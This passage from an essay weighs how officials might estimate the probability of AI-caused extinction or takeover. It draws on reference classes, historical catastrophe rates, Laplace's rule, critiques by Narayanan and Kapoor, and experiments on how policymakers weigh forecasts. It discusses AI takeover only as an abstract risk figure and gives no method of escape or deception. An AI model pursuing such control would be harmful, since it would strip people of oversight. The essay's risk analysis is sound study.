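Much of the spread comes from deciding which species count as intelligent. If only humans do, the megafauna figure is 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers all eight great apes, which have large frontal lobes and in some cases use tools. As far as he knows, the other seven have driven nothing to extinction, so he divides by eight and gets 6.25%. Dividing by all 450 primate species gives 0.11%. If he counts genera (groups of related species) instead, the same fossils give losses of 67% for humans alone, 16.8% averaged over the great apes and 0.9% averaged over the primates.

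Dividing by eight makes sense if superhuman AI is like a typical intelligent species. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that it makes less sense if AI would be the most intelligent of all, which is the case people worry about. But greater intelligence does not always bring power over other species. He also quotes Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice.

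The estimate also depends on how quickly AI affects the world. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, and the estimate covers only fifty. If AI affects the world no faster than a biological species does, the risk over fifty years is close to zero. As an alternative, Freitas-Groff measures time in computations. He uses a forecast of computing power to estimate when AI will have performed as many calculations as all human brains had by the time the megafauna died out. By this measure, fifty years is long enough for the full effect, but there is only about a 25% chance that ten years is. He gives the two measures of time equal weight.

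For past inventions, the probability depends on how he groups them. If none of n inventions has caused extinction, his formula gives 1/(2 + 2n). His figures imply that he counts either nine broad categories of threatening invention, which gives 5%, or 81 separate inventions, which gives 0.6%.

The choice of average changes the estimate more than a hundredfold, from 3.75% to 0.03%, even though Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate before taking the geometric mean. The weights matter just as much. An official who trusted only the other extinction threats would start from about 1 in 19,000, which is below the range Freitas-Groff states.

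Freitas-Groff concludes that estimates of extinction risk in the single digits or low double digits are consistent with history. He says only the megafauna would support a probability much above that. His figures for AI control of the resources people have now run from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%, and he was surprised by how much higher they were than those for extinction. Humans use half the world's land, government spending is 44% of US output, and simple extrapolations put automation at 34% to 69% of the economy.

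These figures for control are a poor guide to the likelihood of catastrophe. Most are proportions rather than probabilities. An AI system could also control resources on people's behalf, and Freitas-Groff notes that a takeover in his sense might even increase human potential.

### Disasters that left survivors

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, covers smaller disasters, for which there is a record. Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 17 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in under ten years, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. He puts the rate of events that kill at least 10% of the population at 0.2% a year, which is about 5% over 25 years.

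The 0.2% figure relies on a pattern among disasters that killed more than 1% of the population, in which those ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. The pattern fails for smaller disasters. It predicts about 0.2 events a year that kill 0.1% of the population, but the record has only 0.08. Steinhardt suggests that some may have gone unreported.

Extending such a pattern to extinction is much riskier. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal deliberately does this with data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and gets a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity in the next fifty years. The death tolls in the data span three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends the trend across seven more. If the trend line curved very slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times lower.

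The rate also depends on the period. Catastrophes were most common between 1850 and 1950, although Steinhardt suspects this reflects better records, and they have been rarer since about 1960. The first half of the twentieth century had nine famines that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population, and the second half had one. Famines make up nearly half of the 17 events, so an official who thinks modern farming has made such famines unlikely should probably use a rate below 2%.

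Steinhardt also asks whether years are the right unit. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before. If catastrophes keep pace with economic growth, there should be many more per decade now. He doesn't see this in his data, but he leaves the question open.

No technology has caused a catastrophe of this size by itself, so Steinhardt thinks that being a new technology is not enough to raise AI's risk far above the base rate. He is worried because AI resembles the things that did cause catastrophes and extinctions. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, as a pathogen does, and AI systems could coordinate like an army. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% risk over 25 years, so two-thirds of his 15% total is a personal judgement about how much the resemblance matters.

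Freitas-Groff's study of extinct animals helps to explain when the species comparison applies. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey becomes scarce. Humans were an exception because they reached places where the animals had not adapted to them, and they could eat something else when one species ran low. He reports that 62–80% of megafauna disappeared in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Eurasia and Africa. An official may learn more from this contrast than from any of the averages, since it suggests that the danger depends heavily on how suddenly a new ability arrives.

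### A record without a catastrophe

AI systems have a short record of their own, and it contains no catastrophe. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. It assumes that, at the start, every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n years with s catastrophes, the probability for the next year is:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

As an illustration, take four years without a catastrophe, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 6. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, or prior, which puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and near 1. The formula becomes:

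(s + 1/2)/(n + 1)

This gives 1 in 10, and with s = 0 the formula is the same one Freitas-Groff used for past inventions. An official could also count model releases. After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the probability for the next release is 1 in 102 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 202 under Jeffreys' prior. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real danger.

The 1 in 102 risk is much lower than 1 in 6, but it covers only one release rather than a year. Under Laplace's rule, after n releases without a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in the next m releases is m/(n + m + 1). If the 100 releases took four years, another year at the same pace would bring 25 more, and the risk would be 25/126, or 20%. That is close to the 17% from counting years.

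The choice of unit makes a large difference once the pace of releases changes. If developers release 100 models next year, counting releases gives a risk of 100/201, or about 50%, while counting years still gives 17%. The official has to judge whether the danger comes with time or with each new model. Freitas-Groff faced the same problem with his data on AI incidents. His estimate was one or two orders of magnitude higher when he treated every company, patent or publication as a separate AI system than when he treated superhuman AI as a single invention.

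The estimate also depends on the year the count begins. If the official starts in 1956, when AI research became a field, there are 70 years without a catastrophe, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of one in the next year.

These probabilities are high mainly because of the priors. Before any evidence, both rules put the chance of a catastrophe in the first year at one half. They would also give one half for the first release, or the first day, and those assumptions contradict one another. titotal describes a similar mistake as "humility bias". Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might modestly put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years at 5%, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his figures for inventions as something like an upper bound, because the prior ignores everything else people know.

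An official who starts from a base rate of 0.1% a year, and holds it as firmly as a thousand years of records would justify, will still estimate about 0.1% after four years without a catastrophe. Four years is too short to show much, since a true risk of 10% a year would still leave a 66% chance of no catastrophe. At 95% confidence, the four years rule out only risks above 53% a year. A hundred model releases without a catastrophe rule out risks above about 3% per release, but only if the next model resembles the previous hundred.

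Extinction poses a further difficulty because anyone who checks the historical record will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) says that historical frequencies will therefore understate risks of this kind, an effect known as the anthropic shadow. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that this effect does not bias estimates from the historical record.

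This dispute hardly matters for AI yet, because surviving four years is weak evidence whichever side is right. It matters more for natural risks over very long periods. Steinhardt's count avoids the problem because a disaster that kills 1% or 10% of humanity leaves many survivors to record it.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject all the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using extinction probabilities in public policy. They base their argument on the claim that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a model of the world, and subjective judgement.

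Induction requires a reference class. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that even an event as unusual as Greece leaving the euro belongs to broader classes, such as failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is far more unusual than that. They mention attempts to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but they think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

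Deduction requires a reliable theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can calculate his exact chance of catching a thief because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or government. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the assumptions behind asteroid forecasts. The assumption also doesn't address control. Freitas-Groff's computational clock has the same weakness.

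That leaves subjective judgement, which they regard as guessing. They read the reasons forecasters gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. They also suspect that the guesses are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but only a small penalty for overestimating a rare risk, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher number.

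The wording of the question can have an even larger effect. In a survey that titotal cites, college graduates asked for a percentage gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI before 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 30 million. The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so it is hard to know which mattered more, but at least one median must be wrong by a huge factor.

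Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want policymakers to respond better to new evidence. They think forecasts of AI's economic effects, or of its performance on realistic tasks, are more useful than forecasts of extinction because forecasters can build a track record on such questions. They accept that extinction forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so by their reasoning an insurer or an AI developer could use an estimate that a regulator should not.

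### How well the replies work

One reply is that probabilities can be useful without a reference class. Rowe and Beard point out that different uses need different degrees of accuracy. An insurer needs a fairly accurate figure, but an official deciding which of two dangers to tackle first only needs to know which is more probable. Groups trying to work together may only need to agree on an upper or lower limit. A number is also clearer than a word like "negligible", which might mean one in a thousand to one person and one in a billion to another.

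This works for discussion and for setting priorities. It does less to justify expensive restrictions, the use Narayanan and Kapoor object to most. Rowe and Beard themselves warn that an overconfident number can lead to worse results than no number.

Tokson replies that governments have often regulated dangers they could not quantify precisely, including climate change and genetic modification. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson says this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws, and he seems right. He recommends that officials follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

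The maximin rule does not settle the question, however. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, so they would not agree that restriction has the better worst case. Tokson also applies the rule only where the risk is more than trivial, which requires an estimate of its probability. He relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The median estimate among AI experts in the 2022 tournament was 3%.

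In another reply, a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can forecast extinction, they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. The commenter added that policies should be beneficial whether the risk is high or negligible. Both points seem correct. They undermine one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for opposing restrictions, but not their argument that a government must be able to justify the limits it puts on people's freedom.

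Rowe and Beard add that a wide range can be a reason to pay more attention. They cite an estimate that puts the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%. A possible 7% a year is alarming, even if policymakers may take such a wide range as a sign that nobody knows anything. This argument is persuasive only when some evidence supports the high end, because complete ignorance would produce a wide range for any event, including an alien invasion.

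A second commenter made a point that supports Narayanan and Kapoor. To judge a measure, an official needs to know how much it would reduce the risk, which the probability of extinction does not show. For an asteroid, the official can compare the measure with doing nothing. It is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean for AI, because companies already work on making their systems controllable to meet customers' demand for products that do what they ask.

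An official who declines to state a probability still chooses one, at least roughly. If the official compares costs and benefits and still rejects the earlier example's $1 billion measure, they are acting as if the probability of the $1 trillion catastrophe is below 0.2%. A government that adopts only policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible will make the same choices as one that gives every estimate of extinction a weight of 0. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they are discussing what a government can justify in public, rather than what officials should privately believe. That distinction is fair, but if the danger is real, a government that declines to act leaves the public exposed to it, and that decision needs a justification too.

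Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no reference class provides a defensible single figure for extinction by AI. Freitas-Groff's range covers a factor of about 1,700, and much of it comes from his own choices about what to count. But even a range that wide is enough for some decisions, so they go too far in saying that the classes are uninformative. Spread evenly over fifty years, his range is about 0.0002% to 0.36% a year. If the loss is $1,000 trillion, a measure that costs $1 billion and halves one year's risk breaks even at the bottom of that range and is a bargain almost everywhere else in it. An official who trusts only the record of other extinction threats would still reject it, since the risk based on that record is about half the break-even level. For a $100 billion measure with the same effect, the break-even risk is 0.02%, which is well inside the range, so officials cannot use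 the reference classes to decide whether to buy it.

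## Experiments on how officials weigh probabilities

Pooling rules are a way to work out how much weight a new estimate deserves. Psychologists and economists have also measured how much weight people give such estimates in practice. They usually ask for an estimate, show the person some evidence, and ask again. The weight on the evidence is then:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (evidence − first answer)

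This is the linear pool's formula, rearranged to find the weight.

Two of the best-known findings seem to conflict. People often underweight a base rate that someone else supplies and overweight an opinion they already hold.

### Base-rate neglect

The standard example is the cab problem, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised. A cab hits somebody at night in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and witnesses in those conditions get the colour right 80% of the time. People typically put the chance that the cab was blue at 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. But out of every 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, and also 17 of the 85 green ones. The cab is therefore blue in only 12 of those 29 cases, or 41%.

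In an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973, participants read short descriptions of people and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants believed the descriptions came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others believed the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The average answer was 50% among those who believed there were 30 engineers and 55% among those who believed there were 70. If a description justifies an answer of 50% with 30 engineers, Bayes' rule gives 84% with 70. Participants used the base rate properly when they had no description, so they evidently understood it, but they mostly ignored it once they read about the person.

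An official could make the same mistake with a panel's report. In the earlier example, the report was 20 times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise, which raised the probability of catastrophe from the base rate of 0.1% to about 2%. An official who forgot the base rate and started from even odds would arrive at 95%.

*Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) describes these experiments as the classic demonstrations of base-rate neglect, but notes that some psychologists dispute how general the neglect is. In 1968 Ward Edwards had described the opposite pattern, conservatism, in which people move too little from a base rate.

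In an August 2026 preprint, Shavit argues that people can neglect two different base rates. One is how common the outcome is, like the share of cabs that are blue. The other is how common the cue is, where a cue is any sign that might predict the outcome. Suppose one panel issues 24 warnings and an accident follows 18 of them, while another issues 8 warnings and an accident follows 6. Both panels are right 75% of the time. Someone who judges by how often a warning and an accident occurred together will still trust the first panel more, because it has three times as many successes.

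Shavit writes a person's judgement of how well a cue C predicts an outcome O as:

judgement = g × [log P(C|O) + a × log P(O) − b × log P(C)]

Here P(C|O) is how often the cue was present when the outcome happened, and g is a scale factor. If a and b are both 1, the bracket is the logarithm of P(O|C), the correct probability of the outcome given the cue. In ordinary base-rate neglect, a is below 1. If b is below 1, the person gives too much weight to common cues.

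Some evidence of the error with common cues comes from a 2011 experiment by Vadillo and colleagues, which Shavit cites. One group saw the cue often and the other saw it rarely. The outcome followed the cue 59% of the time in the first group and 81% in the second, yet the first group judged the outcome more likely after the cue. As Shavit says, the central prediction that a and b vary separately, rather than both reflecting a single tendency to ignore base rates, remains untested.

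Some experimental questions can't show how a cue's frequency affects people's judgments. If participants only choose which of two outcomes is more likely after the same cue, the cue's frequency counts equally for both outcomes and cancels out. To find out whether officials overrate a panel that warns often, an experimenter would need to ask them for a rating or have them choose between panels that warn at different rates.

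### Opinions that people already hold

The participants in the cab problem have no attachment to the 15%. People tend to behave differently when the starting figure is their own.

In adviser experiments, a participant makes an estimate, sees an estimate from an adviser (usually another person, sometimes an algorithm) and then gives a final answer. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger did this in 2000 with questions about the dates of historical events. Participants in such experiments typically move only about a third of the way towards the advice, although moving halfway would usually be more accurate when the adviser knows as much as they do. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. An official who receives only a panel's median also doesn't know the reasons behind it.

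Climate policymakers have similarly discounted scientific forecasts. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (Bosetti, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 217 participants from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation, and the rest were other policymakers. Participants first assigned probabilities to four ranges of global warming by 2100. They then saw a summary of climate models' forecasts, in one of three randomly chosen formats, and stated their probabilities again. Overall, they gave the forecasts less weight than their earlier beliefs.

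Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with European business students, who started with similar beliefs but whose final predictions were closer to the models'. *Communication*, a summary of the research, reports that negotiators changed their predictions even less than other policymakers did, and suggests that policymakers may have been more confident in their first predictions than the students were.

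The policymakers may not have been wrong to update less. Someone who works on climate policy has probably seen similar forecasts before, and should not update again on evidence they have already taken into account. Policymakers also gave the forecasts more weight when the summary showed the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range, while the format made no difference to the students. This effect of format is harder to explain by earlier exposure to similar forecasts.

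A researcher needs to know how uncertain people were at the start to judge whether they update their beliefs too little. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) measured this initial uncertainty in 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level staff in government, while 40% worked for aid organisations and 39% were researchers.

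Participants considered hypothetical programmes of cash payments to families and of school meals, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. They spread their probability over the possible effects on enrolment, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. Vivalt and Coville then showed them results from two hypothetical studies and asked them to spread their probability again. If beliefs and evidence both follow a bell curve, the weight that Bayes' rule gives to the evidence is:

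weight = variance of the belief / (variance of the belief + variance of the evidence)

Suppose an official expects a rise of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4. If the study's standard error is also 1, the weight on its finding is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the official should expect 3 points. If the standard error is 2, the weight is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the official should expect 2.4.

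The weights that participants gave the new figure varied widely. Some clustered near 0, from participants who kept their first estimate, and others near 1, from those who adopted the new figure outright. Only 55% of the weights were between 0 and 1, because many participants moved away from the evidence or overshot it. Careless use of the on-screen sliders could explain some of this, so Vivalt and Coville ran their analysis both with and without the more unusual answers.

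Participants in the experiment gave more weight to good news, meaning results better than they had expected, than to bad news. The difference was 0.17 when the analysis included weights from −0.5 to 1.5, but only about 0.08, and not statistically significant, when it included only weights between 0 and 1. Good news about a catastrophe would be a low probability, so an official with this bias might lean towards the more reassuring of two estimates. That is a guess, since nobody in the experiment was estimating a danger.

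Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how biased the two groups were when updating their beliefs, so knowing the research well does not seem to protect much against this bias.

### Wide ranges and disputed figures

Imprecise evidence should get less weight, as the example with the two standard errors shows. Vivalt and Coville tested whether people follow this rule by randomly giving the hypothetical results narrow or wide confidence intervals. Participants adjusted too little. Relative to Bayes' rule, they gave the evidence about 0.12 more weight when the interval was wide than when it was narrow. This result is less robust than the one about good news, because the difference fell to 0.07 and lost statistical significance when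 the analysis included weights from −0.5 to 1.5.

Vivalt and Coville used their results to simulate a typical participant who reads six studies of a programme. This person ends up expecting enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide. Someone with the same initial beliefs who followed Bayes' rule would expect a rise of 4.1 points, with a range 3.2 points wide. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying on the exact figures. But this kind of overconfidence would be a serious problem with catastrophe estimates, where even the middle half of a panel's answers can range from 0.005% to 1%.

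Participants did respond to wide intervals when they had money to allocate. In another part of the survey, 308 of them saw results from real studies and then divided a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research. They knew that Vivalt and Coville would pick one participant at random and carry out that person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less of the fund than those who saw narrow ones, and 5.7 points more to research. An average result that was one point better raised the share for cash transfers by 7.1 points.

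The way evidence was described also affected how people weighed it. In a follow-up, 877 people recruited online bid tokens for the results of studies of varying precision. For the most precise study, Bayes' rule implied a bid of about 40 tokens. Participants bid 22 on average when they saw a confidence interval and 26 when they saw the equivalent sample size. For the least precise study, the right bid was about 5, and they bid 17 with a confidence interval and 15 with a sample size. Sample sizes therefore helped a little. The number of experts on a panel would be a poor guide to its precision, though, because a panel of 100 experts who have read the same few papers does not have ten times as much evidence as a panel of 10.

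Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on a draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins.

Insurers show a similar preference when they set prices. From the late 1980s, Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther asked insurance professionals what they would charge to cover hypothetical risks. The professionals quoted higher prices when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was well established, even though the best estimate of that probability was the same.

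In an experiment with American insurers, published in 2011, Laure Cabantous and colleagues compared a known probability with a range that experts agreed on and with precise figures on which experts disagreed. The insurers charged more for both kinds of uncertainty than for the known probability. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge most when the experts disagreed, but for house fires they charged more when the experts agreed on a range.

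Suppose a policy pays $1 million if a disaster happens. If everyone agrees that the yearly probability is 1%, the expected payout is $10,000 a year. If half of the experts say 0.5% and half say 1.5%, the average is still 1%, so the expected payout is the same. An insurer who added such a surcharge by basing the price on an expected payout of $15,000 would be giving all the weight to the higher estimate.

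This caution can be sensible. An insurer with a thousand separate policies at a known 1% risk expects about ten claims a year, and good and bad luck largely cancel out across customers. If the true rate could be either 0.5% or 1.5%, the insurer should expect either five claims or fifteen, and needs enough money for fifteen. Selling more policies doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the rate. But if a regulator has to spread a budget over several dangers, paying extra to reduce an uncertain risk may leave less for a known one.

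### Numbers or words

If decision-makers prefer known probabilities, they might be more willing to act on "65%" than on "likely", since the number looks better established. Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers, partly because they worry that precise figures would make guesses look rigorous. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern on 3,017 people recruited online and 407 national security officials taking advanced military courses, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel.

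In the first experiment, participants read about proposed missions such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw the probabilities as words and others saw them as percentages. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were at the suspected compound and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were there. There was an even chance that soldiers would be killed or wounded. Participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate their support for the mission and for waiting for more information.

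Officials were, if anything, less willing to act when they saw numbers instead of words. Among 199 officials who saw only this version of the rescue, average support for going ahead was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers also made the online participants less willing to act, by an average of 0.45 points across all the missions. In the main sample of 208 officials, support fell by 0.92 points for the same version of the rescue but by only 0.10 points across all the missions, a difference well within what chance could produce.

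Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the numbers made people think harder about the risks or made them distrust the judgements. One possible reason for the effect is that participants could multiply the numbers. With a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the plan has a 52% chance of success. "Likely" and "very likely" can't be multiplied, and a plan described in those words sounds more promising than one with a roughly even chance of success. If this explanation is right, numbers should matter most for estimates that consist of a chain of steps, as many estimates of AI catastrophe do.

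The second experiment reversed the task. It asked the main group of officials and 1,561 online participants to estimate the probability that each of 35 statements about foreign affairs was true, either as a percentage or by choosing one of seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, on which lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if it is not.

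Officials who used numbers had scores about 14% worse than those who used words. The size of this gap depends on how the researchers convert phrases into numbers, because each phrase covers a range of probabilities. Other conversion methods gave gaps from 6% to 17%. Overconfidence explained most of the gap. Numerical answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for verbal answers. Among participants with better-than-average accuracy, scores did not differ significantly between those who used numbers and those who used words.

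So it may be reasonable to ask skilled forecasters for numbers and pass them on to officials, while being more careful about asking officials for their own. The better participants' results only indirectly support using forecasters' numbers, because these participants were answering mostly factual questions rather than forecasting rare events.

### How sure officials are

Friedman (2025) gathered a much larger set of officials' estimates for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. The set contains 63,130 judgements made between 2015 and 2023 by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements, such as a claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. The data seem to include some of the officials from the 2017 study,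 so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

The officials were badly overconfident. Statements that they thought had a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they put at 10% were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have earned a score of 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that.

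Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that identified the original superforecasters, were much better calibrated than the officials. Their 95% forecasts came true about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials' 95% judgements. Some of the difference may be due to the two groups answering different questions.

The officials were no more reliable when they expressed probabilities in words than when they used percentages. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. They were somewhat more overconfident about forecasts than about statements of fact, although Friedman could not ensure that the two kinds of question were equally difficult.

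Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its reverse. For example, some judged the probability that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others judged the probability that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for each pair should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. A panel asked only for the probability of a catastrophe might give too high a figure for the same reason. An organiser could check by asking half the members for the probability that no catastrophe will happen.

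Friedman advises officials to treat claims that seem likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and claims that seem unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. This is reasonable for statements that are true about half the time, but it would make no sense for rare disasters, where it would mean raising a 0.1% base rate to nearly 40%.

Bayes' rule offers a way to adapt the advice. Suppose half of the statements in a set are true, and those that officials put at 90% are true 57% of the time. An official's "90%" is then evidence with a likelihood ratio of 57/43, or about 1.3, compared with 9 for a perfectly calibrated "90%". A ratio of 1.3 raises a base rate of 0.1% to only 0.13%, still below the 0.2% threshold for the $1 billion safety measure in the earlier example. Estimates from specialists who have studied a question for weeks may well deserve a higher ratio than officials' answers to a quick survey. But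 the calculation shows why an official who discounts an overconfident source should move back towards the base rate, not towards 50%.

Brief training made officials' judgements more accurate. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a short explanation, taking about two minutes, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read it (lower scores are better). About 91% of the improvement came from making less extreme judgements. The trained group still did worse than if it had answered 50% every time. Each official took the survey only once, so Friedman could not tell how long the benefit lasts.

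### From ordinary questions to rare disasters

None of these experiments showed officials an estimate of AI catastrophe alongside a base rate. Most concerned familiar subjects, and the probabilities in the national security studies were mostly large enough to express in ordinary words. On the seven-phrase scale that Friedman and colleagues used, "remote" covers 0% to 14%. An official who thought in those terms would put the record's 0.1% and the panel's 10% in the same category, even though the $1 billion measure is worth buying at only one of those probabilities.

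The Paris experiment comes closest to the problem of AI risk because the policymakers were judging forecasts for 2100 that nobody could yet check. But they were estimating future warming, and climate models rest on a physical theory, which models of AI catastrophe lack.

Surveys also measure quick judgements, whereas real decisions about AI usually pass through several people, with staff to check the figures. Friedman notes that discussion can correct individual errors when a group's members hold varied views, but can make them worse when members think alike, so it is hard to say whether an institution would reduce the errors or add to them.

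How an official will regard the base rate is the hardest thing to predict. If it is only a statistic in a briefing paper, and the panel's report is vivid and detailed, the cab problem suggests that the official will give the base rate too little weight. An official who has long believed that such disasters almost never happen may instead discount the panel's estimate too heavily, as they might any other adviser's. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by asking some officials for their own probability before showing them the historical record and the panel's estimate, and showing other officials both figures at the start.

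## Forecasts made by AI systems

Officials may now get probabilities from AI systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, which sells AI forecasts, has already worked for the British government. The article also lists insurance as a possible use. AI forecasters are new even when they assess a familiar hazard such as flooding, and AI catastrophe is a new hazard as well.

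### Advice from algorithms

Psychologists studied how people react to computer forecasts well before language models existed, and two of their best-known results seem to contradict each other.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether their reward would depend on an algorithm's future predictions or a person's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a person who forecast worse, even if they had seen the algorithm beat the person. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

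Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making an estimate about an image and predicting how popular songs would be.

The results are compatible because the conditions differed. Aversion is strongest in people who have seen the algorithm make mistakes. Appreciation weakened when the alternative to the algorithm's estimate was the participant's own instead of another person's. It also weakened with expertise. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

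An official who is experienced, already has a view on AI risk, and has seen an AI forecaster get something wrong meets all three conditions for giving its forecasts too little weight. A newcomer choosing between an AI system and an unknown expert might give the AI system too much weight. Both conclusions are extrapolations, since neither set of experiments was about rare disasters.

Even a perfectly calibrated AI forecaster will sometimes look wrong. One in ten of the events it gives a 90% chance will not happen, so if it publishes several hundred such forecasts, officials will have dozens of apparent failures to remember.

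Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. They also cite a survey of 240 firms in which those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors. But when the risk is small, an adjustment of a fraction of a percentage point can reverse a decision. Lowering an estimate from 0.3% to 0.1% would do so for the earlier example's $1 billion safety measure, which is worth buying above 0.2%.

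Language models can also explain their forecasts, which older algorithms mostly could not. People may discount advice partly because they don't know the adviser's reasons, so explanations could lead them to give a forecast more weight even if it is no more accurate. However, Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of AI estimates than of human ones, even when the AI system is at least as accurate, because human experts have institutional standing that software lacks.

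### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or forecast them. Dataset questions come from templates that the institute fills in with data such as share prices and economic statistics. Scores run from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess, and are adjusted for difficulty, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results.

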